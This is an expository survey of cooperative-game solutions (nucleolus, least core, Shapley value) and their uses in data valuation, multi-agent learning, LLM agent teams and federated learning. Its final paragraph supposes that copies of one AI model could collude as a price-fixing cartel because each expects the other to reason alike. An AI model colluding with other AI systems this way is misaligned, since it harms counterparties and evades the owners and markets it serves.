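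Aziz and Csáji study the nucleon, which ranks coalitions by the fraction of their worth that they receive. The proportional nucleolus uses the same ranking, but the nucleon ignores coalitions worth nothing and can contain more than one division. They give a fast algorithm for finding the nucleon in ordinary matching games and prove that finding it is NP-hard when players can have three partners. The proof adds two new players who can earn 1 with each other and nothing with anybody else. The nucleon gives this pair exactly 1 if the original game has a core and less if it doesn't. When the pair is added to the majority game, for example, it gets 4/5 and each original player gets 2/5. The pair's payment therefore shows whether the original game has a core, which is already known to be hard to determine.

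The same method applies to kidney exchange between countries, where pairs of patients with incompatible donors swap donors. Computing an exact nucleon in this setting is NP-hard even if no country has more than three patients.

Two other papers from 2026 concern games in which a coalition earns 1 for each complete set of resources it can assemble. In *Matroid Packing Games* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a complete set might be a team that can cover every task, or a group of links that connects every location in a network. Any two complete sets without spare members have the same size, and one can exchange their members in a regular way. These exchanges reduce the exponentially many comparisons between coalitions to a manageable number of comparisons between players who could replace each other. The nucleolus can then be computed in polynomial time, whether or not the core is empty. This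 contrasts sharply with the spanning-tree games of 1998, which also concern networks that connect everybody but are based on the cost of connecting a coalition rather than the number of separate networks its links can form.

The other paper, *The Core and the Nucleolus of S-T Transversal Games* (Liu, Xiao and Fang, 2026), considers links between suppliers and customers. A complete set of links must connect every supplier to some customer and every customer to some supplier. The paper gives fast algorithms for testing whether the core is empty and, if it is not, computing the nucleolus.

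### A dispute over convex games

In a convex game, finding the largest excess is a submodular function minimization problem, for which fast algorithms exist. The nucleolus can therefore be computed in polynomial time, as Faigle, Kern and Kuipers showed in 2001. Their algorithm uses the ellipsoid method, which encloses the solution in a region and shrinks that region step by step. The method is slow in practice, and rounding errors can accumulate until it fails.

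Maggiorano, Sosso and Stauffer (2025), in *Faster Algorithms for the Least-Core value and the Nucleolus in Convex Games*, propose an algorithm that avoids it:

1. Find the largest excess in the least core, and a coalition S that has this excess at every least-core division. This settles the total payments to S and to the other players.
2. Treat S and the remaining players as two separate reduced games. In each, a group can work alone or hire the whole of the other side at its settled total.
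3. Repeat the procedure in each reduced game until every player is alone.

The idea comes from an unpublished manuscript by Kuipers, in which Maggiorano and colleagues found a mistake. The manuscript considered only hiring all of the departed sets of players or none, but after several rounds a group should also be able to hire just some of them.

Their counterexample has four players. The coalitions {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} earn 3, {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 4} earn 6, all four players together earn 10, and every other coalition earns nothing. The least core runs from (3, 3, 2, 2) to (2, 4, 2, 2), so players 3 and 4 get 2 each and players 1 and 2 share the remaining 6. Player 2 can hire player 3 alone, earn 3 and keep 1. If he hires both players 3 and 4, he loses 1. The correct worths are therefore 0 for player 1 and 1 for player 2, and the nucleolus is (2.5, 3.5, 2, 2). The manuscript's rule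 would have given player 2 a worth of 0 and led to (3, 3, 2, 2).

Meinhardt argues that the corrected algorithm also fails. In his view, reduced games cannot single out the nucleolus because the core and the pre-kernel are consistent too. He reads the algorithm as allowing a start from any least-core division. In the same example, he starts from (2, 4, 2, 2) and forms the reduced game for players 2, 3 and 4. Its nucleolus is (4, 2, 2), but the nucleolus of the whole game gives them (3.5, 2, 2). He concludes that the algorithm could at best verify a nucleolus that was already known.

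His general point about consistency is right, but the example does not refute the algorithm. The algorithm separates groups of players only when each group's total is the same at every least-core division, so it would not separate player 1 at this stage, because player 1's payoff varies from 2 to 3 across the least core. It could start by separating player 3, who gets 2 at every least-core division. In the remaining game, players 1, 2 and 4 are worth 0, 1 and 0 alone, players 1 and 2 are worth 4 together, and all three are worth 8. Player 4 gets 2 at every least-core division of this game, which leaves players 1 and 2 with the two-player game above. The starting division does not matter, because the algorithm uses only totals that are the same at every least-core division.

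Meinhardt's practical objection is stronger. He estimates the running time at about n⁸ steps, so the algorithm would be faster than one that takes 2ⁿ steps only for games with at least 44 players. Maggiorano and colleagues give a less favourable bound of about n¹⁸ evaluations of the characteristic function, using the best combinatorial routine they cite for the minimization. This is less than 2ⁿ only for at least 126 players. They estimate a still higher bound for the ellipsoid algorithm, but acknowledge that neither estimate is likely to be tight. Their improvement for the least core is firmer, lowering the bound by a factor of n³ compared with Kuipers's approach.

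Meinhardt prefers to compute the pre-kernel, which in a convex game contains only the pre-nucleolus. His method typically solves n + 1 systems of linear equations, each in about n³ steps. This count assumes that the maximum surpluses can be found quickly. In a convex game they can, but only with the kind of minimization he criticises his rivals for using. In general, each maximum surplus is the largest of 2ⁿ⁻² excesses. Meinhardt reports that his software has handled up to 35 players on a machine with three terabytes of memory.

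### Estimating the least core from a sample

All these algorithms assume that they can look up or calculate any coalition's worth. In machine learning, measuring the worth of one coalition may require training a model. Wang, Yang and Jia (2021), in *Improving Cooperative Game Theory-Based Data Valuation via Data Utility Learning*, describe games in which the players are items of training data and a coalition's worth is the accuracy of a model trained on those items alone. Even 15 items have 32,768 subsets, each requiring its own training run.

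In 2021 Tom Yan and Ariel Procaccia proposed to draw coalitions at random, measure only their worths, and solve the linear program for the least core with those coalitions alone. They proved that a sample whose size is proportional to

(n + log(1/Δ)) / δ²

is large enough. With probability at least 1 − Δ, the resulting division leaves at most a fraction δ of coalitions with an excess above the true least-core value, when coalitions are weighted by their chance of being drawn. The result holds because a division consists of only n numbers. With so few numbers to adjust, it is unlikely to satisfy a large random sample of coalitions while failing many of the rest.

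According to Wang and colleagues, if we also allow a small additional excess, the required sample size grows only with the logarithm of n. But it also depends on the ratio between the largest and smallest worths, so this reduction can disappear if some coalitions are worth almost nothing.

The guarantee does not limit how badly the remaining coalitions fare. With 32 players and δ at 1%, there can be almost 43 million of them. They may also be the ones most likely to leave. A coalition drawn at random from 32 players has about 16 members, so the sample will hardly ever include a pair who could do well by themselves.

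Wang and colleagues reduce the number of training runs by training a small neural network to predict the worths of unmeasured coalitions. In a test with 15 flowers from a standard dataset, they measured about 500 subsets and used the network to predict the rest. This gave much better estimates of both the least core and the Shapley value than the measurements alone. However, the predictions introduce an additional error that depends on how good they are.

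### Paying creators whose work a model uses

Harris, Prasad and Trockman's *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026) applies the least core to people whose work appears in a language model's context, the material the model reads before it answers. For example, a search assistant might read 32 web pages to answer a question, or a video generator might use the likenesses of several actors. The players are the creators, and a coalition's worth is the reward that the answer or video would have earned with only their material. The full group's worth is 1. Harris and colleagues chose the least core because it prioritizes the creators' incentives.

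The platform sees only the reward for the full group and has to estimate the other worths, perhaps by asking a model to judge them. Let ε* be the smallest possible largest excess under the true worths v, and let ε̂ be the same quantity under the estimates v̂. Harris and colleagues prove that

|ε* − ε̂| ≤ max over λ of Σ λ(S) |v(S) − v̂(S)|,

where λ ranges over the probability distributions on coalitions that include every creator with the same probability. These are the balanced weights of Bondareva and Shapley's condition for a core, rescaled to add up to 1. If no estimate is off by more than d, a division in the estimated least core also leaves no coalition with a true excess more than 2d above ε*.

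Their example shows why the proportion of wrong estimates is a poor guide. Suppose an even number of creators is split into two equal groups, A and B, and an answer is correct only if it can draw on everyone in A. Paying the whole reward to A leaves no coalition with a complaint, so ε* is 0. Suppose the estimates also count an answer as correct if it can draw on everyone in B. (The published formula says "and" here, but the result requires "or".) Each group then appears to be worth 1, but the two have only 1 to share, so one of them gets at most 1/2 and ε̂ is 1/2. With 32 creators, the estimates are wrong for only one coalition in 65,537, and this fraction shrinks exponentially as the number of creators grows.

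Misjudging B alone would move the largest excess from 0 to 1/2. The bound is always at least half of the largest single error, because a coalition and its complement, each with probability 1/2, form one of the allowed distributions. It therefore improves on using the largest error by at most a factor of two. When worths are either 0 or 1, misjudging even one coalition makes the bound at least 1/2.

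Harris and colleagues find a division by first solving the linear program for a short list of coalitions. They then look for a coalition that is underpaid in the result, add it to the list and solve again. They search either by drawing coalitions at random or by asking a language model which creators seem underpaid. When worths are 0 or 1 and adding material never lowers a coalition's worth, only the smallest successful coalitions matter. If n of these are missing from the initial list, a search that always finds the worst-paid successful coalition needs at most n + 1 rounds.

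They tested this on questions with 10 or 32 documents each, from an existing benchmark and from a set of their own. Gemini 3 Flash answered each question from a coalition's documents alone, and a further call graded the answer, so each worth cost two calls. The results for 32 documents were as follows:

| Method | Model calls | Excess, existing benchmark | Excess, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
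| Yan and Procaccia's sampling | 8,192 | about 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Growing list, random search | about 2,200 (median, existing benchmark) | about 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Growing list, model-guided search | 64–145 (medians) | 0.51–0.80 across versions and question sets | 0.51–0.80 across versions and question sets |

The growing list with random search used 3 to 17 times fewer calls than the older method for a similar result. With 10 documents, it used 30 to 60 calls instead of about 1,000. A single call that asked the model for a fair division came within about 20% of the older method's excess on the existing benchmark and 10% on the new questions.

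The excesses are large partly because documents repeat one another. If three separate groups of documents can each answer the question, one of them must get 1/3 or less, so no division can bring the largest excess below 2/3. The figures also leave out the largest excesses. Harris and colleagues tested each division on 4,096 random coalitions and reported the excess that only 1% of them exceeded, because one answer based on the model's outside knowledge could push the maximum to 1. This is a reasonable way to handle noise, but the savings therefore apply to typical coalitions, while the least core depends on the worst-treated one.

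Methods with similar excesses can also pay very different people. On the existing benchmark, the older sampling method gave something to 72% of the irrelevant documents and nothing to 3.6% of the documents labelled sufficient on their own. Model-guided search gave something to at most 2% of the irrelevant documents, but some versions gave nothing to as many as 47% of the sufficient ones. The creator of a sufficient document that received nothing could fairly complain, even if the division scores well on stability.

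### Choosing a point in the least core

A platform that wants one division from the least core could compute the nucleolus, but the nucleolus is difficult to estimate from a sample. It also depends on excesses smaller than the largest, and a sample may miss the coalitions that determine them. In the four-player example above, leaving {2, 3} out of the data would not change the largest excess, but it would move the nucleolus from (2.5, 3.5, 2, 2) to (3, 3, 2, 2). Sampling guarantees for the largest excess therefore do not apply to the nucleolus. Harris and colleagues, citing Yan and Procaccia, add that the nucleolus is computationally hard even to approximate.

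The usual alternative is the egalitarian least core, the least-core division with the smallest sum of squared payoffs. Yan and Procaccia used it to break ties, and Harris and colleagues compute it alongside the least core itself. In their experiments, it roughly doubled the share of documents that received anything under the growing-list methods, with little effect on the excess. For the warehouse team it gives (14.5, 14.5, 7), the same as the nucleolus. In the four-player example it gives (3, 3, 2, 2), because it equalises payoffs as far as the least core allows and takes no further account of what players 2 and 3 could earn together. It is a simpler rule with a different idea of fairness, so it should not be treated as an estimate of the nucleolus.

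*Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026) describes the entropic least core, which Kera and co-authors proposed. It selects a division by a smooth rule with an adjustable parameter, called the temperature. As the temperature falls, the division approaches the nucleolus. A user can therefore accept a division further from the nucleolus in return for an easier calculation.

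Some conclusions do not require choosing a point. Nagarajan and colleagues use the least core to explain image classifiers. The players are parts of an image, and a coalition's worth is the classifier's score for a label such as "cat" given only those parts. In one experiment, they added a red marker to every dog picture and some of the cat pictures in a set, so that the marker became a sign of a dog.

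Suppose the marker lowers a cat picture's score by 2 and the least core's largest excess is 0.5. The rest of the picture must then receive at least its score without the marker, minus 0.5, so every least-core division gives the marker −1.5 or less. The Shapley value may give the marker more, because it also counts the marker's effect when most of the cat is hidden. However, Kera and co-authors found that sampling coalitions can make harmful features like the marker harder to identify, even when it identifies useful features well.

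## Dividing payoffs among machine-learning agents

A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. When a team of agents earns a single reward, somebody has to decide how much of it to credit to each agent. Which solution fits depends largely on who owns the agents.

If one company owns all the agents in a team, the credits are a training signal. No agent can leave and nobody spends the credits, so a division is good if it helps the team learn. If each agent has a different owner, the payoffs are income, and an owner who gets too little can withdraw. Garrido-Merchán therefore treats the core as a constraint on a federation of independent owners, but only as a diagnostic for a single owner.

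### Credits for a single owner's agents

For training, Garrido-Merchán recommends the Shapley value because it always exists and is continuous, but the nucleolus shares both advantages whenever there is an imputation. A better argument is that the Shapley value is linear, so errors in the estimated worths cancel out in the average payoff if they average zero. Suppose that in the three-player glove market the estimate of v(13), whose true value is 1, is 0.8 half the time and 1.2 the other half. Player 2's estimated Shapley value is then 0.233 or 0.1, which averages to the correct 1/6. The estimated nucleolus gives player 2 either 0.1 or 0, which averages to 0.05 instead of the correct 0.

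Yan and colleagues proved that the total squared error in the Shapley payoffs is at most 2/n times the total squared error in the worths. If the errors follow no particular pattern, the expected total is at most 6/n times the average squared error of a single worth. The nucleolus depends on at most 2n − 2 coalitions, so it averages over far fewer errors.

Redundant agents are another reason for a single owner to prefer the Shapley value. In the glove market, the nucleolus gives the two left-glove agents no credit, because either could do the other's job. If both respond by doing nothing, the team earns nothing. The Shapley value gives each of them 1/6. Its drawback, as Garrido-Merchán points out, is that it rewards agents whose participation isn't necessary.

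When one owner trains all the agents, their credits need to add up to the team's reward only if the training method requires it. A common training signal, the difference reward, is the team's reward minus what it would have been if the agent had taken some default action. If the default is to be absent, the warehouse team's difference rewards are 20, 20 and 10, which add up to 50, although the team's reward is 36 pallets. Garrido-Merchán shows that the subtraction does not change which actions are worth taking, because the amount subtracted does not depend on the agent's own action. The difference reward takes one additional evaluation per agent, whereas an exact Shapley value averages over 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions.

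*Cooperative Game-Theoretic Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via the Core* (2025) argues that Shapley-based training in effect assumes a convex game, in which the Shapley value lies in the core. That assumption matters if the credits have to keep groups of agents from leaving, but agents that belong to a single owner cannot leave.

### What a coalition of agents is worth

In training, the usual way to measure a coalition's worth is to run the team with a default policy in place of every agent outside the coalition. The choice of default can change the division. Suppose robot 1 can move 10 pallets without robot 2, robot 2 can move 4 without robot 1, and together they can move 20. The kernel, the nucleolus and the Shapley value all give (13, 7). But if an absent robot stands still by default, and robot 2 is blocking the doorway, robot 1 alone moves nothing. All three then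 give (8, 12), which raises robot 2's share by 5.

Standing still may be a reasonable baseline for training. But if the robots have different owners, the relevant figure is what robot 1's owner could earn after the partnership has ended and robot 2 has left the building.

Another approach is to estimate the worths from the results of past teams, as Yan and colleagues did with their 36 agents. Given one agent, their pairwise model could also choose two teammates, and the resulting team usually achieved more than 95% of the best possible score.

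But predicting a team's score does not determine how to divide it. Yan and colleagues proved that results from teams of only one size may not be enough to identify the individual and pairwise terms, and all the teams in this test had three members. Adding 4 to an agent's individual strength and subtracting 2 from its synergy with every other agent, for example, would not change the predicted score of any team of three. But in each of the agent's teams, its Shapley value would rise by 2 and each teammate's would fall by 1. The pre-nucleolus would change in the same way, since the two solutions agree in pairwise games.

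### Nucleolus Q-learning

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Nucleolus Credit Assignment for Effective Coalitions in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, used the nucleolus to train teams that have to split up and work on separate subtasks. Their method builds on Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the total future reward, or Q-value, of each action it could take. It works as follows:

1. Each agent i has a neural network that estimates its own Q-value, Qᵢ, from what it has observed. Another network produces the weights wᵢ that divide the team's Q-value among the agents.
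2. A further network estimates V(s, a_C), the worth of coalition C when the state of the environment is s and its members take the actions a_C. Its input has placeholders for the actions of everyone outside C, so nobody has to run the coalition by itself.
3. The largest excess is ξ(s, a) = max [V(s, a_C) − Σ Qᵢ(s, aᵢ)], where the maximum is over coalitions and their actions, and the sum is over the members of C.
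4. The agents learn towards the target wᵢ × [R + γ × (best Q-value in the next state) + λ ξ(s, a)], averaged over possible next states. Here R is the reward, γ discounts future rewards, and λ sets the importance of the excess.

Limiting the largest excess is a condition for the least core, not the nucleolus, which also ranks the smaller excesses. In the four-glove market, for example, the largest excess is 0 at every division (t, t, 1 − t, 1 − t), so limiting it does not distinguish the equal split from (0, 0, 1, 1).

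The signs in the published equations are also puzzling. This kind of training normally limits a quantity by subtracting a penalty and increasing its weight while the quantity is too large. But Li and colleagues add λξ, and their algorithm lowers λ when ξ is positive. If these are not misprints, an underpaid coalition raises the target for the whole team, and this effect fades while the coalition remains underpaid. The nucleolus would instead move credit from other agents to the underpaid ones.

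Li and colleagues prove that learning converges if

Σ max wᵢ ≤ 1 / (γ + λ),

where the maximum is over agent i's actions and the sum is over the agents. This leaves little room for the excess term. The weights must add up to 1 if the credits are to add up to the team's Q-value, so the condition requires γ + λ to be at most 1. With γ at 0.99, λ could be no more than 0.01.

They also state that every agent's Q-value is higher in the best coalition structure than in any other. Cooperative games do not guarantee this. If all three players in the majority game could earn 1.2 together, and each pair still earned 1, the nucleolus would give each player 0.4, but any two could get 0.5 each by forming a pair.

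The first test was a pursuit game with eight predators and four prey, where a capture takes at least two predators. The nucleolus method learned quickly, but its results varied more than those of some other methods. QMIX, which combines the agents' Q-values so that the total never falls when one of them rises, performed best at the end and caught the prey in about 25 turns.

The second test used six battles from the video game StarCraft. The other methods compared were VDN, which adds up the agents' Q-values; OW-QMIX, a weighted version of QMIX; and SHAQ, which uses the Shapley value. The table gives approximate final win rates on each map.

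| Map | Nucleolus | VDN | QMIX | OW-QMIX | SHAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 100% | 85% | 80% | just under 100% | 45% |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 100% | 80% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| 3s_vs_5z | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% at most |
| 5m_vs_6m | 100% | below 40% | 100% | below 40% | 70% |
| 8m_vs_9m | 80% | 50% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| corridor | above 90% | 80% | 20% at most | 20% at most | 20% at most |

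The advantages are clearest on the last two maps. Li and colleagues also report a better final win rate on 5m_vs_6m, but QMIX reaches nearly the same level there, though it takes longer.

These are good results for the method as a whole, but they do not show that the nucleolus caused them. Li and colleagues report no run with the excess term switched off, so the improvement could come from the additional network or from the way the weights divide the Q-value. They do include pictures of agents splitting into groups on three maps. On the corridor map, two units draw most of the enemy's fire while two other pairs attack smaller groups of enemies. They give no comparable pictures for the other methods, which may also have learned to divide up the work.

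### Teams of language models

A team can also perform worse than one of its members. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of language models 32 kinds of puzzle that a single model could usually solve with all the information. Each model saw only part of the puzzle, and the two could discuss it for up to 50 exchanges. For all 11 models tested, two copies working together did worse on average than one copy with the full puzzle. Pairs of the weakest models succeeded only about half as often as a single copy.

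Sun and colleagues also paired three strong models with a weak one, GPT-4.1 nano. Two copies of nano together scored 0.352 out of 1. The ranges below depend on which model went first.

| Stronger model | Two copies | Paired with nano | Pre-nucleolus (stronger model, nano) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.869 | 0.731–0.732 | about (0.62, 0.11) |
| GPT-5 | 0.932 | 0.706–0.756 | (0.643, 0.063) to (0.668, 0.088) |
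| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.802 | 0.718–0.728 | (0.584, 0.134) to (0.589, 0.139) |

Sun and colleagues use the score of two copies of a model as that model's stand-alone worth. No mixed pair then earns enough to give both members their stand-alone worths, so there is no imputation. As with the two music teachers who would earn less by sharing a room, only the pre-kernel and pre-nucleolus still apply. Both split the shortfall equally, so when nano starts, GPT-5 and nano each get 0.264 less than their stand-alone worth.

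Better teamwork could not create an imputation for any of these pairs, because the stand-alone worths of nano and each strong model add up to more than 1, the maximum score. Comparing each pair with its stronger member is more informative. A pair with a perfect score would beat the stronger model, but all six of these pairs, counting both orders, score below it, so a single owner would do better to leave nano out.

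The result also depends on what counts as working alone. Sun and colleagues' formal definition gives a single model the whole puzzle, while their table uses two copies of that model. If different owners each held one part and refused to share it, a model working alone would see only its own part, which is not enough to determine the answer. The stand-alone worths could then be low enough for an imputation to exist.

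Telling pairs of copies to support their claims, question their partner, combine both views and check the answer recovered about 38% of the loss. The loss also shrank as the models became more capable, and stronger models than these are now available.

Overlapping skills can cause the same problem. In *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026), the game is submodular, meaning that an agent adds no more to a larger coalition than to a smaller one inside it. The paper leaves open when such a game has a core. If the property holds for every coalition, including the empty one with a worth of zero, each agent that joins adds at most what it could earn alone, so v(N) cannot exceed the sum of the stand-alone worths. A core division must give the agents at least that sum, so the game has no core, and no imputation, unless every coalition earns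 exactly what its members could earn separately.

### Agents that cannot pay one another

Agents often choose their partners without being able to transfer any of their payoff to them. If the warehouse team had to share equally within whatever group forms, players 1 and 2 would do better without player 3. If they left, the workers would move 30 pallets instead of 36. The nucleolus avoids this loss by giving player 3 only 7, so that players 1 and 2 have a reason to stay.

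*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) studied this kind of game with six agents built on 2024 versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. The agents formed groups to answer questions, and each agent's payoff was its group's worth divided by the number of members. An outcome is Nash-stable if no single agent can gain by joining another group or working alone, though several agents might still gain by leaving together. The full warehouse team is Nash-stable under equal sharing, because neither player 1 nor player 2 gains by leaving alone.

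When the prompt told agents to compare the groups' skills and coordination costs, 73.2% of episodes ended in a Nash-stable outcome. The figure was 58.4% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 41.8% when the prompt only asked for a preference.

The experimenters checked stability by asking the agents whether they would rather move, so the 73.2% measures how often the agents' stated preferences settled. These figures do not show that the agents found groups in which nobody could earn more. Guo and colleagues calculate a group's worth by averaging its best scores in three skills and subtracting a coordination cost of 0.15 × k^1.3, where k is the number of members. By this formula, every agent gets at least 0.51 alone, at most 0.20 in a pair and even less in a larger group, so the only Nash-stable outcome is for everyone to work alone.

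Earlier protocols for software agents did use side payments. In the 1990s Onn Shehory, Sarit Kraus and Matthias Klusch designed procedures in which agents form coalitions step by step and divide the earnings according to the kernel. To keep the calculations manageable, they limited the size of the coalitions agents had to consider. The kernel suits this kind of negotiation because two agents can correct an imbalance between them with a single transfer. *Graph Neural Networks, Deep Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Topic Modeling* (Chalkiadakis, Akasiadis and colleagues, 2025) still lists the kernel among the solutions relevant to multi-agent learning, along with the nucleolus, bargaining set and stable set.

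### Payments in federated learning

In federated learning, organisations train a model together without pooling their raw data. Khan, ten Thij and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Nucleolus for Incentive Allocation in Vertical Federated Learning*, considered a case in which one organisation wants to make predictions about its customers, and others hold additional information about the same people. They used the Talmudic rule to decide how much it should pay them:

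- The estate is the improvement in the model's performance when everyone contributes.
- Each contributor's claim is the improvement when only that contributor joins.

In a test on spam email, the estate was 147 and the claims were 106, 52 and 99, and the rule awarded 64, 26 and 57. Because the estate covered more than half of the total claims, the second contributor lost half of her claim and the other two lost 42 each. The method requires only n + 2 trained models for n contributors (one without any of them, one with each of them separately and one with all of them), while measuring every coalition would require 2ⁿ.

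The saving comes from replacing the original game with a simpler bankruptcy game defined by the claims. The payments are the nucleolus of this new game, in which a coalition's worth is no longer the improvement its data would produce. If two contributors' data are useless separately but valuable together, both claims are zero and both contributors get nothing. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out such interactions.

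Later work used the least core. Ni, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Sustainable Federated Learning Ecosystem*, simulated a cloud provider, an online shop, a university and a bank that train a model to detect attacks on their networks. They assumed profit is proportional to the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1. Paying by the amount of data gives the cloud provider 48% of the profit. Paying each participant by how much the score falls when it leaves gives the bank more than the university. The least core reverses that order, because the university and the cloud provider can reach a score of 0.70 together, while the bank reaches 0.28 alone.

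The university and cloud provider score 0.46 and 0.49 separately, which add up to 0.94 before rounding, well above 0.70, although Ni and colleagues describe them as a synergistic pair. Adding the bank's stand-alone score brings the total to 1.22, more than the full group could achieve, so this game has no imputation either. If nobody receives a negative amount, at least one of these three must get at least 0.07 less than its stand-alone score.

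They also simulated 16 participants and reduced the number of models from 65,534 to 97. Their procedure adds participants to a coalition one at a time and stops when a new participant raises the coalition's score by less than 0.1 or that score comes within 0.1 of the full group's. It could miss three participants whose data are valuable only in combination, because the second to join would seem to add nothing.

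Models differ from money because one can copy them. If every participant gets the full model, nobody's copy is worse because the others also have one. Filter, Möller and Özçep (2025), in *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning*, build on earlier work by Sim and colleagues in which each participant receives a model of a chosen quality. Participant i in coalition C gets

rᵢ = (φᵢ / φ*)^ρ × v(C),

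where φᵢ is a measure of i's contribution, φ* is the largest such measure in the coalition and ρ is between 0 and 1. At ρ = 0 everyone gets the best model, and at ρ = 1 quality is proportional to contribution. Filter and colleagues measure contributions by the factor, rather than the amount, by which a participant improves a model.

Rewarding participants for their contributions can still leave some worse off than if they had worked alone. Suppose two participants can build models of quality 0.8 and 0.6 alone, and 0.8 together. Their ordinary Shapley values are 0.5 and 0.3, so at ρ = 1 the second gets a model of quality 0.48, worse than the one she can build alone. At ρ = 0.5 she gets a model of quality 0.62, so she has a reason to join.

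The excess has no meaning in this setting, because the summed quality of several copies of the model doesn't measure what a coalition could do by itself. If more data never makes the model worse and everyone receives the full model, no group can do better by leaving. Only the cost of the data remains to be divided. Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025), in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, propose paying each participant exactly what its samples cost. They prove that participants cannot gain by misleading this mechanism, and that no other payment rule based on contributions has this property in their setting.

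### Copies and false identities

Copying an agent changes its bargaining position. Suppose one agent holds a left glove and another holds a right glove. Each needs the other, so the kernel, nucleolus and Shapley value all give them 1/2 each. If somebody copies the left-glove agent along with its glove and gives the copy to a separate owner, the game becomes the three-player glove market, where the nucleolus pays both left-glove agents nothing.

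Their total payoff also falls under the Shapley value, but gradually. With k copies it is 1/(k + 1), so two copies share 1/3 and nine share 1/10. Under either solution, the owner of the right-glove agent has a reason to give away copies of the left-glove agent. One extra copy would raise his income from 1/2 to 1 under the nucleolus, or to 2/3 under the Shapley value.

The effect is the opposite when agents are substitutes from the start. If two sellers offer the same dataset and a second copy adds nothing, any rule that treats them alike pays each half. If one of them registers twice, that seller gets 2/3. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that in submodular games where copies are redundant, a player who registers twice never loses under the Shapley value and can gain.

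The bankruptcy rule has this weakness too. When Khan and colleagues duplicated the third contributor in the spam test, the estate stayed at 147, but the two copies together received 80.67, up from the 57 that the contributor had received alone. They present this as evidence that the rule treats equal contributors equally, but acknowledge that equal treatment does not detect redundant data.

An agent can also register as two players without duplicating anything. Suppose the left-glove agent registers its glove and the key to the glove's box as separate players. All three players are now necessary, so each gets 1/3, and the left-glove agent gets 2/3 in total instead of 1/2.

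In other games, splitting lowers a player's payoff. Suppose a voter with two votes faces two voters with one vote each, and a decision needs three votes. Nothing can pass without the first voter, so the nucleolus gives her everything. If she splits into two voters with one vote each, all four voters are interchangeable, and her two together get only 1/2. Her Shapley value also falls, from 2/3 to 1/2.

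*False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) proves that splitting in two can at most double a voter's Shapley value, but can also reduce it by a factor proportional to the number of voters. Deciding whether a profitable split exists is NP-hard, though fast methods exist when voters hold small numbers of votes. A platform should not rely on this difficulty, because the manipulation in the glove and key example requires no calculation.

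A more direct remedy is to treat owners, not agents, as the players. An owner with two left-glove agents then gets 1/2, the same as with one, and registering the key separately has no effect. But the platform has to know who owns each agent, and a false identity hides that.

If the two left-glove agents really have separate owners, the stable set allows them to act as a cartel and share whatever price they get. Copies of the same model might do this more easily than two strangers, since each could expect the other to reason as it does. Their owners might see the cartel as protection against anyone who can duplicate their agents, while the owner of the right-glove agent might see it as price-fixing. At a price of 1/2, the copies would get as much in total as the original agent got before it was copied, but the stable set does not determine the price.
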